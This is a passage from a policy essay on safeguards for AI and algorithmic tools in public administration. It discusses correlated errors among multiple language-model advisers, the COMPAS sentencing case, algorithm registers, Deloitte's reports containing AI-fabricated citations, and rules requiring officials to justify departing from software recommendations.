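Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors for the vote's disappointing result. Shared errors are probably only part of the reason, because the weakest model had a full vote despite being right just 57.7% of the time. Some of the shared errors may come from bad questions. All 15 models missed five questions, including one that required a document they had not received and one that the researchers considered ambiguous.

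The models' answers grouped by ability more than by company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agency that bought the best model from each of three companies could satisfy a rule requiring multiple vendors and still have three advisers that tend to agree.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes when they rely on the same evidence. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three AI agents judged the outcomes of bets on real events. Their majority verdict was right 82.93% of the time, well below the accuracy that would have been possible if their errors had been independent. The agents often failed on the same question because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. The same could easily happen with Keller's forty pages.

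Confident agreement between different companies' models is a weak safeguard too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test of 46 difficult science questions, six of which GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again, though there were too few such cases to rule out chance.

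### What a rule should measure

The agency needs to know how often its advisers are wrong on the same claims. A rule based on the number of vendors would be easy to enforce but would not measure this. The agency could have specialists establish the right answers for several hundred closed claims, then test every adviser on them, including any human expert who will sit on the panel. The results should include each adviser's accuracy, how often all of them were wrong together, and how often a unanimous recommendation was wrong. As with override rates, the last figure should be reported separately for refusals.

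Kim and Manrique measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That measure doesn't help on a yes-or-no question, because two advisers who are both wrong about Keller must have given the same answer. However, how often both advisers are wrong about the same person does vary.

Chen proves that comparing advisers two at a time is not enough either. In the example above, any two advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, and all three were wrong on 16% of claims. But three advisers with the same accuracy and the same pairwise correlations could all be wrong on as few as 9% of claims or as many as 19.5%. When Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with about 2% predicted from the pairwise correlations.

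An agency can also use how often all the advisers are wrong together to judge whether a panel is worth buying. If every adviser is wrong on a claim, no vote among them can be right. Suppose the best adviser is right on 90% of claims and all of them are wrong on 7%. Voting, or choosing the best adviser for each claim, could then add at most three percentage points. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the Colombian vote did worse than the best model even though a perfect choice among the 15 models would have gained almost eight points.

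An agency could narrow its choice of models before paying specialists to check claims. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shorten their answers when combined, since texts that share patterns compress better together. Models whose writing had less in common by this measure also made fewer of the same mistakes on ten tests. After correcting for chance, shared failure was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones. Similarity of meaning showed no such relationship. But the association was modest after allowing for ability and meaning (a correlation of about −0.2), so the method could help an agency draw up a shortlist but could not replace a test on real claims.

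The rule would also need a minimum standard of accuracy. Otherwise, the easiest way to reduce shared mistakes would be to add an adviser who makes many mistakes that the others don't.

### What it costs

Running several models is cheap, and Chen's reported experiments cost about $270. The larger expenses are separate contracts, security checks, connections to the case system, and verified answers to test against. If two specialists each spent 20 minutes on each of 500 closed claims, the work would take 333 hours, about a fifth of a full-time working year. A sample of about this size still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Chen's 17 joint failures out of 330 are consistent with a true rate between 3% and 8%.

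The agency would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed its model, which could be often. According to AlgorithmWatch, the British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025 and was being wound down by October, partly because departments could get Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. If several departments make the same switch, those that used different advisers can end up sharing one without anyone deciding that they should.

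Using several AI advisers reduces efficiency mainly by giving officials more to read. If Brandt and her colleagues spent one minute on each additional explanation, two more advisers would add about 3,300 hours a year for 100,000 claims, or two full-time jobs. The agency could save this time by showing officials only the majority's answer, but they would miss the dissent, which is most likely to make them re-examine the claim.

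Disputed claims take longer still. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would disagree on 63% of claims. Reading each of those files for 20 minutes would take 21,000 hours a year, the work of about 12 people. With the common draw, the advisers would disagree on 31.5% of claims, and six people could do the work. As with the confirmation tree, shared mistakes make the procedure appear to require less work.

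A human expert adds waiting time as well as working time. An occupational therapist might need only half an hour for Keller's claim, but if she has a three-week backlog, he waits three weeks for his benefit. The agency would probably have to reserve her for claims with conflicting medical evidence.

Reading two more AI explanations on every claim takes 3,300 hours. In the same time, a second official could read one file in ten from beginning to end. Unless the agency's tests show that the extra models make different mistakes, the second official is probably a better use of the time, especially if she can make phone calls.

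## Disclosure to judges and to the public

Disclosure is cheaper than paying a second official to read files and make phone calls, because an authority can write one warning or web page and use it for every case. It can also reach people outside the office. If Laura Brandt knows how often the software is wrong, she may give its recommendation less weight. Martin Keller could correct a fact the software misread. Journalists and ombudsmen could press the agency to fix the tool or withdraw it, and someone reading an official report that AI helped to write could check the footnotes before acting on it. These four audiences need different information, so a notice written for one may be useless to another.

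### Eric Loomis's risk score

The best-known rule about warning officials comes from a criminal case in Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. On a scale of one to ten, COMPAS rates the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

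The same report included a notice to the judge that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long. He still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was secret, that using it meant judging him as a member of a group, and that it took his gender into account. The judge answered that the score had only reinforced his own view and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

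In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, accepting that the judge had given the COMPAS score little or no weight. It also held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that a judge who weighs a score alongside other factors is still sentencing the defendant as an individual. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, so the other grounds for it were probably strong.

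The judge's assurance is still weak evidence that the score did not influence him. He had read it before he passed sentence, and anchoring could have affected him without his noticing. Nobody had recorded his view of the case before he read the score.

### What judges now have to read

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores also may not be the determining factor in judging whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

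Every background report with a COMPAS score must list these limits. It should also warn the judge that:

- the company that makes COMPAS, Northpointe, keeps its method secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
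- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court said that these warnings should change as new research appears. But they omit how often the tool is wrong and in which cases, which is what a judge would most need to know. The warning about race, for example, gives no error rates. The news organisation ProPublica, whose analysis the court cited, had found that COMPAS wrongly gave higher-risk ratings to 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the court said it was in no position to judge the research. That explains the vague wording, but a trial judge is no better able to assess it.

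Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. This requirement is harder to skip than a printed warning, although a judge could copy the same assessment into every case.

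Loomis's case is also a reason to doubt that printed warnings work. His judge had a report that listed two of the three limits, but still mentioned the score as a reason for ruling out probation.

### An experiment with the warning

Researchers tested part of the Wisconsin warning in an experiment published in 2019. They recruited 225 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each read the profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Participants earned one dollar, plus two more if over 65% of their predictions were right.

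The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 75. The first saw only the profiles and was right 54.2% of the time. The second also saw each person's COMPAS score and was right 51.0% of the time. The third saw the score with a sentence about possible bias against minorities and was right 53.5% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants would have done better by copying COMPAS, which was right 65% of the time.

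When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning. Some said they had ignored the scores, while others said they had relied heavily on them, used them as a starting point or used them to check their own answers.

This is weaker evidence against warnings than it may seem. The scores had not significantly changed accuracy in the first place, so the warning had little harm to correct. The sample was also small, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the warning's effect on accuracy between one percentage point worse and six points better. The warning was about race, so it might have changed how people rated black and white defendants, which overall accuracy would not reveal. The participants saw only one of the five Wisconsin cautions and, unlike judges, did not have to give reasons.

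In a second experiment with the same 40 profiles, the researchers showed one group scores that were up to three points too low and another group scores that were up to three points too high. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average and the second at 5.96. The false scores moved people's ratings by about two points, even though the real scores had made no clear difference to accuracy. Neither group saw a warning, so the experiment does not show whether one would have reduced the effect.

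### Explanations and accuracy figures

Explaining why the software reached its answer may not be more useful than giving a general warning. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and his co-authors found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The clinicians choosing antidepressants in the EDPS's example had a similar problem.

Explanations can help if they make the answer easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and her co-authors reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Whether explanations reduced over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort it saves. Solving mazes is very different from government work, but the argument fits Brandt's position well, because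 she has a minute per claim and will only check what she can check in seconds.

For Keller's claim, the software could put the sentence from the phone note beside its recommendation. Brandt would see the words "on good days" without searching through forty pages. She would still not learn about the physiotherapist's report. The software ignored it, which is part of Keller's problem, and this kind of explanation shows only what the software used.

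Accuracy figures that are too general have a similar weakness. Suppose the software is right on 90 claims out of 100. It might be right on 98% of the 80 simple claims but only 58% of the 20 with conflicting medical evidence, which would then account for more than eight of the ten errors. If the notice read "wrong on four in ten claims like this one", Brandt would know which files to open.

The agency would also have to give her time to open the files. Reading a fifth of 100,000 files for 20 minutes each would take about 6,700 hours a year, or four full-time staff. Without that time, she would mostly learn from the notice that she was probably missing something.

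Even telling people how confident an AI is in each answer may not improve their decisions. In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and two co-authors, this information helped people judge when to trust the AI, but to make better final decisions they also needed to know something the AI did not.

### Telling the person affected

When disclosure leaves officials' judgement unchanged, the main reason to keep it is that the person affected may know facts the official does not. Keller, unlike Brandt, knows how often he walks to the shop. Even if Brandt would approve the refusal either way, a letter listing what the software relied on gives Keller something to contest.

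The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied partly on this idea. Loomis had the same risk assessment as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers. The list recorded, for example, that he had 12 previous arrests and had returned to custody at least five times while on parole. He could have corrected any wrong answers, and he could also argue that the scores did not fit his circumstances.

But he could not see how much each answer counted or how the formula turned them into a score. His expert witness said that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The justices thought that access to the answers and the score was enough. That is reasonable if the mistake is a wrong arrest count, but someone whose answers are all correct can still get a misleading score, and would need the method, and probably a statistician, to prove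 it.

Keller's mistake is of a kind that is easier to catch through disclosure. His letter could say, "Our software recorded that you walk to your local shop. The test is whether you can walk 50 metres on most days." He would notice at once that something was missing. An overpayment risk score of 82, or a statement that the agency "may use automated tools", would tell him much less.

If an official wrote these explanations by hand at five minutes each, 10,000 refusals a year would take about 830 hours, or half of a full-time job. Suppose 1,000 of those refusals were wrong, and one in five of the claimants affected spotted the mistake and won an appeal. The agency would correct 200 decisions and spend about four hours writing explanations for every decision corrected, plus the time spent on appeals. If the software printed the facts it had used, most of the writing would take almost no staff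 time.

The other 800 people in this example would not benefit, though. Disclosure moves the work of finding errors from the agency to claimants, some of whom are ill, do not read the language well or cannot face an appeal. Its value also depends on who answers complaints. In the Dutch city described below, complaints go back to the caseworker who handled the case, which gives claimants a poor second chance if that caseworker approved the decision in a minute.

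### The Avola entry in a Dutch register

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms an authority uses, with their purpose and safeguards. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. One of those in use was Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

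Avola turns the written rules on eligibility into software, so it is much closer to a checklist than to COMPAS. Legal experts check that it follows the law. Its entry marks it as high-risk and lists the data it uses, the laws it applies, and how to complain or request documents. The entry also states that Avola makes no automatic decisions, because a caseworker has the final say.

The researchers interviewed city staff and ran workshops with some of them, along with two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from campaign groups. Eight people took part in all. The researchers asked what someone could learn about Avola from the entry and mapped everything else that affected its use.

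A legal adviser from one of the campaign groups pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make their decisions. Caseworkers may be short of time, and they may have to write a report if they disagree with Avola's recommendation, because quality assurance staff check whether departures from it are justified. A member of the public who reads "final say" would not know about these pressures.

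The entry also has a "yes" for whether the city has assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but it does not include who took part, when they did it or what they found. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence of rights violations. However, the assessment's answer about error rates was that mistakes happen and are so marginal "that no number can be attached". The city could have estimated the number by checking a sample of decisions. An interview with a city employee suggested that the lack of detail in the answers was probably due to a lack of expertise or resources.

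Avola's incident reports go to the company that built the software, but the campaigners could not tell whether these reports described individual cases or only technical faults. If the city handles each complaint separately and doesn't count errors, it may correct one claimant's decision and leave the same mistake in the software for everyone else.

de Troya and colleagues worked out how such failures could happen and did not observe them. In one of their scenarios, Avola receives out-of-date personal data and wrongly recommends refusal, and the caseworker approves it because the software "implements the law". It is plausible, but the study included no caseworkers or claimants, so it cannot say how often anything like this occurs. It is better evidence about what outsiders can learn from a register.

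Ordinary claimants may not be the right readers for a register. Rotterdam's audit office concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. One ombudsman employee in the Avola study said the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen care more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system works. The campaigners thought that journalists, academics and campaigners like themselves were more likely than citizens to make a freedom of information request. A register for those intermediaries would include the full assessments, error rates, the usual time per case and the share of recommended refusals that caseworkers change. A short plain-language summary could serve everyone else.

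Registers may also improve administration even if few people read them. Research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, cited by de Troya and colleagues, found that filling in the entries has a "disciplinary effect" on authorities, making them take stock of their algorithms and think about the risks. For example, an agency that has to report an error rate might discover that it has never measured one.

### Public records in Britain and Australia

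Britain has a national version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which gives public bodies a template for describing their tools. According to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*, the government launched it in November 2021 and had published 125 records by April 2026.

Government sources differ on when the standard became compulsory. The OECD post gives the date as 2025, but the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in a written answer that it was February 2024 (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). The government seems to have introduced the duty in stages. Murray also said that records must cover a tool's role in decisions, human oversight, technical details and risks. By the end of 2025, the government had met a target to publish a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The target did not include the many public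 bodies attached to those departments.

The number of tools in use is uncertain, so it is hard to tell whether 125 is a lot. In February 2026, Murray was asked whether the government keeps a register of all its AI systems and pointed to the ATRS (*Government Departments*, 2026). But the standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. A department could decide that a program for summarising files does neither, even if the summary determines the outcome of a case. The duty also doesn't apply to local councils, so it excludes many of the social workers who use AI to summarise assessments.

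Australia's information regulator looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four said they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Nine mentioned automation without saying whether they used it, and ten did not mention it. Some of those 19 agencies may not automate decisions at all, but the public cannot tell from their websites.

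One agency in the review stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be accurate, because a fee calculator may not count as AI. The regulator recommended that agencies describe every type of automated decision-making, from simple calculators to machine learning. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have also had to publish statements about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or not very informative.

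### Deloitte's undisclosed use of AI

A register describes tools that agencies use repeatedly, so a minister would not learn from it that a consultant had used a chatbot to help write one report. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered a 237-page report in July 2025, and the department published it with no mention of AI.

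Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the report. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, the first he noticed was a nonexistent book attributed to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, which was more serious because the department had commissioned what amounted to an audit of its own legal compliance.

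The department seems to have learned of the problem from a journalist. Correspondence from DEWR shows that a deputy secretary forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for a reply by the end of the day. Deloitte then produced a corrected version, dated 26 September. *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes the new methodology section in that version, where Deloitte states that it used a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for "traceability and documentation gaps". The department had licensed the system and hosted it on its own cloud account, so some staff may have known Deloitte was using it, but readers of the original version did not.

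Deloitte did not say whether AI had caused the errors. According to Fortune (2025), the firm maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in a letter of 14 October. CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the original price.

If the July version had included the same sentence about GPT-4o, readers might have been more careful. But they still could not have told from it which passages came from the software or whether anyone had checked them. A more useful statement would name the person who opened every source and confirmed every quotation. Checking 150 references at five minutes each would take about 12 hours. The statement would also be useful in a report written without AI, since people invent and misquote sources too.

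A similar case followed in Canada. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a C$1.6 million Deloitte report on health staffing for a provincial government, which cited several nonexistent studies under real researchers' names. Publishing the truth about a document achieves less when no one has the power to follow it up. In August 2026 a watchdog said that it could not investigate Deloitte's use of AI (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Internal emails also showed that Deloitte had helped to write the government's response to the reporting.

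Some later rules do require officials to disclose AI drafting. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes guidance from March and April 2026 for staff at Australia's Department of Finance. Staff must disclose AI use when the content significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, when no subject expert has checked it, or when readers could mistake it for human work. They need not disclose AI use in routine drafts and summaries that a staff member has reviewed and approved.

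The guidance is for the department's own staff, so it would not have bound Deloitte. It would also be difficult to apply in an office like Brandt's. A claimant would almost certainly assume that a person wrote an AI-drafted refusal letter, which is a reason to disclose the AI's role. But Brandt has reviewed and approved the letter, perhaps in 20 seconds, and that review counts against requiring disclosure. An exemption for reviewed drafts relies on the review being genuine, but disclosure is most useful when an official has approved a letter without properly checking it.

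In the United States, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written a contract clause on AI that takes effect on 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause applies when the government is buying AI. It generally excludes tools that contractors use internally and do not deliver to the government. The clause therefore might not cover a consultant who used a chatbot to write a report, unless the contracting officer specified otherwise.

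### Paperwork, trust and gaming

Most of this paperwork takes little time compared with reading files. If each of the 125 British records took someone a week to prepare, the total would be under three years of one person's time. Warnings on individual cases take more time than they appear to. Ten seconds of reading on each of 100,000 claims comes to about 280 hours a year, and takes up a sixth of Brandt's minute per claim. She would probably stop reading the warning within a week, which would save the time but remove the benefit.

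The larger drawback of disclosure may be lost trust. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not. Officials and consultants therefore have a reason to keep quiet, or to decide that their use was too routine to mention. Silence can also backfire, but only if someone notices. Deloitte gave a refund and apologised because an expert happened to recognise a false reference.

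People ought to trust a tool less if it makes many mistakes, so a loss of trust is not always bad. The Dutch national register's goals include increasing trust in government and making government easier to scrutinise, and the two can conflict. A full account of Avola's errors would help outsiders scrutinise it but might well make them more suspicious. An entry that records only that a caseworker has the final say is more likely to raise trust, whether or not the caseworker has time to use that power.

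Disclosure can also help people game a system. If Keller learned that the software counts trips to the shop, he might leave them out of his next phone call. According to the OECD post, the British government is still working out how to balance transparency with security, including cyber threats. The danger depends on the tool. Avola applies published laws, so describing its rules tells claimants little they could not already find. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which defendants cannot change, and Northpointe kept its formula secret for business reasons. A model that selects claims for fraud checks is more vulnerable, because someone who knew its thresholds could stay just below them. The agency could keep those thresholds private and still tell each claimant which facts it had recorded about them.

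## Rules that make officials justify departing from the AI

Laura Brandt can read a warning about the software and carry on as before. A rule requiring her to give reasons is harder to ignore because it applies when she makes a decision. Such rules usually require her to explain a decision only if she departs from the software's recommendation, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. The requirement still seems fair, since a claimant she refuses against the recommendation deserves to know why, and so does her manager.

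If a written reason takes five minutes, each recommendation Brandt rejects puts her five claims behind her target of 60 an hour. At her present rate of one rejection in a hundred claims, she would barely notice. But if the software were wrong on ten claims in a hundred and she caught all ten, those hundred claims would take 150 minutes instead of 100. She might suspect that the recommendation to refuse Martin Keller is wrong but let it stand because she isn't sure enough to spend five minutes on it.

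Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures gives this some support, since the extra typing discouraged both good and bad rejections. Whether requiring reasons improves decisions therefore depends on which kind of rejection officials would otherwise make more often, and that is hard to find out.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky tried a very light version of the rule in its bail system, which Albright (2024) describes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Between 2011 and 2013, a court employee phoned a judge with the details of a case within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. The judge never saw the defendant and took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to be released.

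The employee also told the judge whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. This rating came from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, that gave each person between 0 and 24 points. Anyone with 13 or fewer points was rated low or moderate risk.

On 8 June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation to release all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could depart from it by giving a reason, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

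Judges would have had to change their practice considerably to follow the recommendation. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for people with fewer than 4 points.

Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from just before and after the change. Judges had already been hearing the risk levels, so the recommendation gave them no new information, but it still raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. Judges departed from the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

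Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would get the blame. A judge who releases someone without money bail looks foolish if that person commits a crime, but less so if the legislature recommended the release. On this account, the judge demands money when *dD* is smaller than *mM*. Here *m* is the chance that a released defendant misses court or is rearrested, and *M* is the trouble this causes the judge. Similarly, *d* is the chance that a defendant stays in jail if the judge demands money, and *D* is the trouble that causes the judge.

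As an invented example, suppose *m* is 20%, *M* is 10, *d* is 50% and *D* is 3. The judge's expected loss is 1.5 from demanding money and 2 from releasing the defendant, so the judge demands money. If some of the blame shifts from the judge to the recommendation and *M* falls to 6, the expected loss from release drops to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant even though the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

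Officials who depart from the AI can also be blamed for it. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed six people. Some critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The risk of such blame gives officials a strong motive to follow the software, even if nobody asks them for a written reason when they depart from it.

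The study cannot show how much the duty to give a reason mattered in Kentucky, because the recommendation that judges had to justify departing from was also new. Giving a reason took only a few words on the phone, so the duty may have had very little effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that the law professor Megan Stevenson found a rise of 13 percentage points in releases without money bail, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges in both Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations.

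### Departures and race

The best argument for making officials justify departures is that they may depart for bad reasons. In Kentucky, Black defendants gained less from the new recommendation than white defendants with identical risk scores. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, since those who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, reports that judges also departed from it more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white ones, and that the disparity was not observable before the law took effect.

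Kentucky's judges had to give reasons for their departures, but the gap still opened. They could cite "flight risk" for almost any defendant, so the rule did little to separate sound departures from biased ones. A stricter rule would require judges to cite a fact about the defendant, such as two missed court dates. But Kentucky's checklist already counted missed court dates, so a judge who cited them would be counting them twice.

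It seems common for officials to depart from a tool by giving different weight to facts it already uses. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that judges who depart often penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. They may be right to, if the tool gives these facts too little weight. But a judge who does this is disagreeing with the formula, not using new information about the defendant. The form for justifying a departure could therefore ask for either something the software did not take into account or an explanation of why its weighting is wrong in this case.

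RAND also found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. If the judges had similar cases, a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on which judge decided. Requiring judges to give reasons for departures might narrow that range by making the strictest judges reconsider. But a court can find those judges without asking for reasons, by counting each judge's departures and comparing them by race.

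### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a stronger check than a few words on the phone. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect there, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical model has given the worker a score from 1 to 20, using records such as the family's past contact with child welfare services and the criminal justice system. If the model scored the risk of the child being placed in foster care or elsewhere outside the home at 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

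The county later found that some of the model's inputs had wrongly come through as zero, so workers had seen some scores that were too high or too low, although most were correct or very close. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. They used 11,802 reports, leaving out those that the law requires the county to investigate, because workers had no real choice about them.

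Workers investigated 66% of the families with a mandatory label, and 57% of those who had the label only because of the fault. They therefore departed from the label more often when it was wrong, so having to get approval each time evidently did not stop them from using their judgement. But they still investigated more than half of the families whom the system had labelled by mistake.

Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Later visits by social workers suggest this was good judgement. The county opened a case or offered services to more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

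The approval rule may explain some of this difference, because workers needed permission to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate a low-scoring one. The difference may also arise because missing a child in danger is a far worse mistake than making an unnecessary visit. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

It is also hard to say what the label achieved. Before the model arrived, workers investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such families. But the rate was about the same whether or not the fault had hidden a family's high score, so something other than the label must have drawn workers' attention to many of these cases.

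That was probably the underlying records. Workers could still look these up, and the records were often correct where the model's inputs were not. The workers had also learned to judge reports before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well. Their data end in December 2017, so newer staff may have behaved differently. Brandt has a minute per claim, and so has much less opportunity to do what these workers did.

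The benchmark in this study was the model's corrected score, not the truth about each child. The workers therefore showed they could catch a computing fault. Cases where the model worked as designed but was still wrong may be harder to catch, because the records would offer fewer clues.

Unlike in Kentucky, departures in Allegheny County did not noticeably widen racial gaps. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced the model. A supervisor who reads the file may check bias better than a phrase spoken over the phone, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

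### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Britain's immigration department, the Home Office, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to the department's records and recommends the next immigration action for staff to consider. Staff can accept or reject each recommendation.

In August 2025, the campaign group Privacy International filed a complaint about IPIC and another Home Office tool. According to Computer Weekly, the group claims that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Requiring staff to fill in a box to reject a recommendation, but not to accept one, would be such a nudge.

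The Home Office had already defended the tool in a freedom of information dispute, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) settled in its *Decision notice* (2024). The department said that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system.

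If that is right, accepting also takes some work, and the extra step gives an official another chance to notice a mistake. The absence of targets is another point in the tool's favour, since targets helped make review a formality in the Robodebt scheme. An outsider would have to compare every click and text box to know which choice takes less work. The user guides might show this, but the Home Office blacked out parts of them, and the ICO agreed that people could use the missing details to evade immigration enforcement.

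The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC when deciding what the department had to publish, but it did not test how carefully staff review recommendations. The department's yearly check doesn't test this either. It takes a random sample of data from a rule or feature, so it might find a rule that picks out the wrong people, but it would probably miss an official who accepts every recommendation.

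Written reasons for rejections would help an agency correct faulty rules. If 40 officials rejected the same kind of recommendation because the person's address was out of date, someone could fix the address data. An agency that abolished these reasons to make rejection easier would lose that information. It already learns nothing about the faulty recommendations that officials accept without comment.

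### Mistakes that leave no trace

An agency would be justified in making it hard for officials to depart from the AI's recommendations if those departures were usually mistakes. It is hard to tell whether they are, because some outcomes can't be observed. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have committed one if released.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people, but a judge keeps 40 of them in jail. Of the 60 she releases, 9 (15%) commit another offence. If she is good at spotting danger, perhaps 16 of the 40 in jail would have offended, compared with about 6 if she had picked them at random. The court's records look the same either way, so the judge gets no feedback on her 40 departures and cannot learn from the bad ones.

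Benefits decisions have the same problem. If Brandt pays someone against the software's advice, a later check may reveal an overpayment recorded under her name. If she wrongly refuses someone the software would have paid, the mistake comes to light only if the claimant appeals. In Allegheny County, nobody visited the families whom workers decided not to investigate, so the figures on opened cases leave those families out.

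When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can get around part of the problem. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour is some evidence of whether the strict judge would have been right to jail them. This does not help with defendants whom every judge would jail. A trial that shows judges a recommendation in randomly chosen cases can measure the recommendation's overall effect, but cannot show what any particular jailed person would have done if released.

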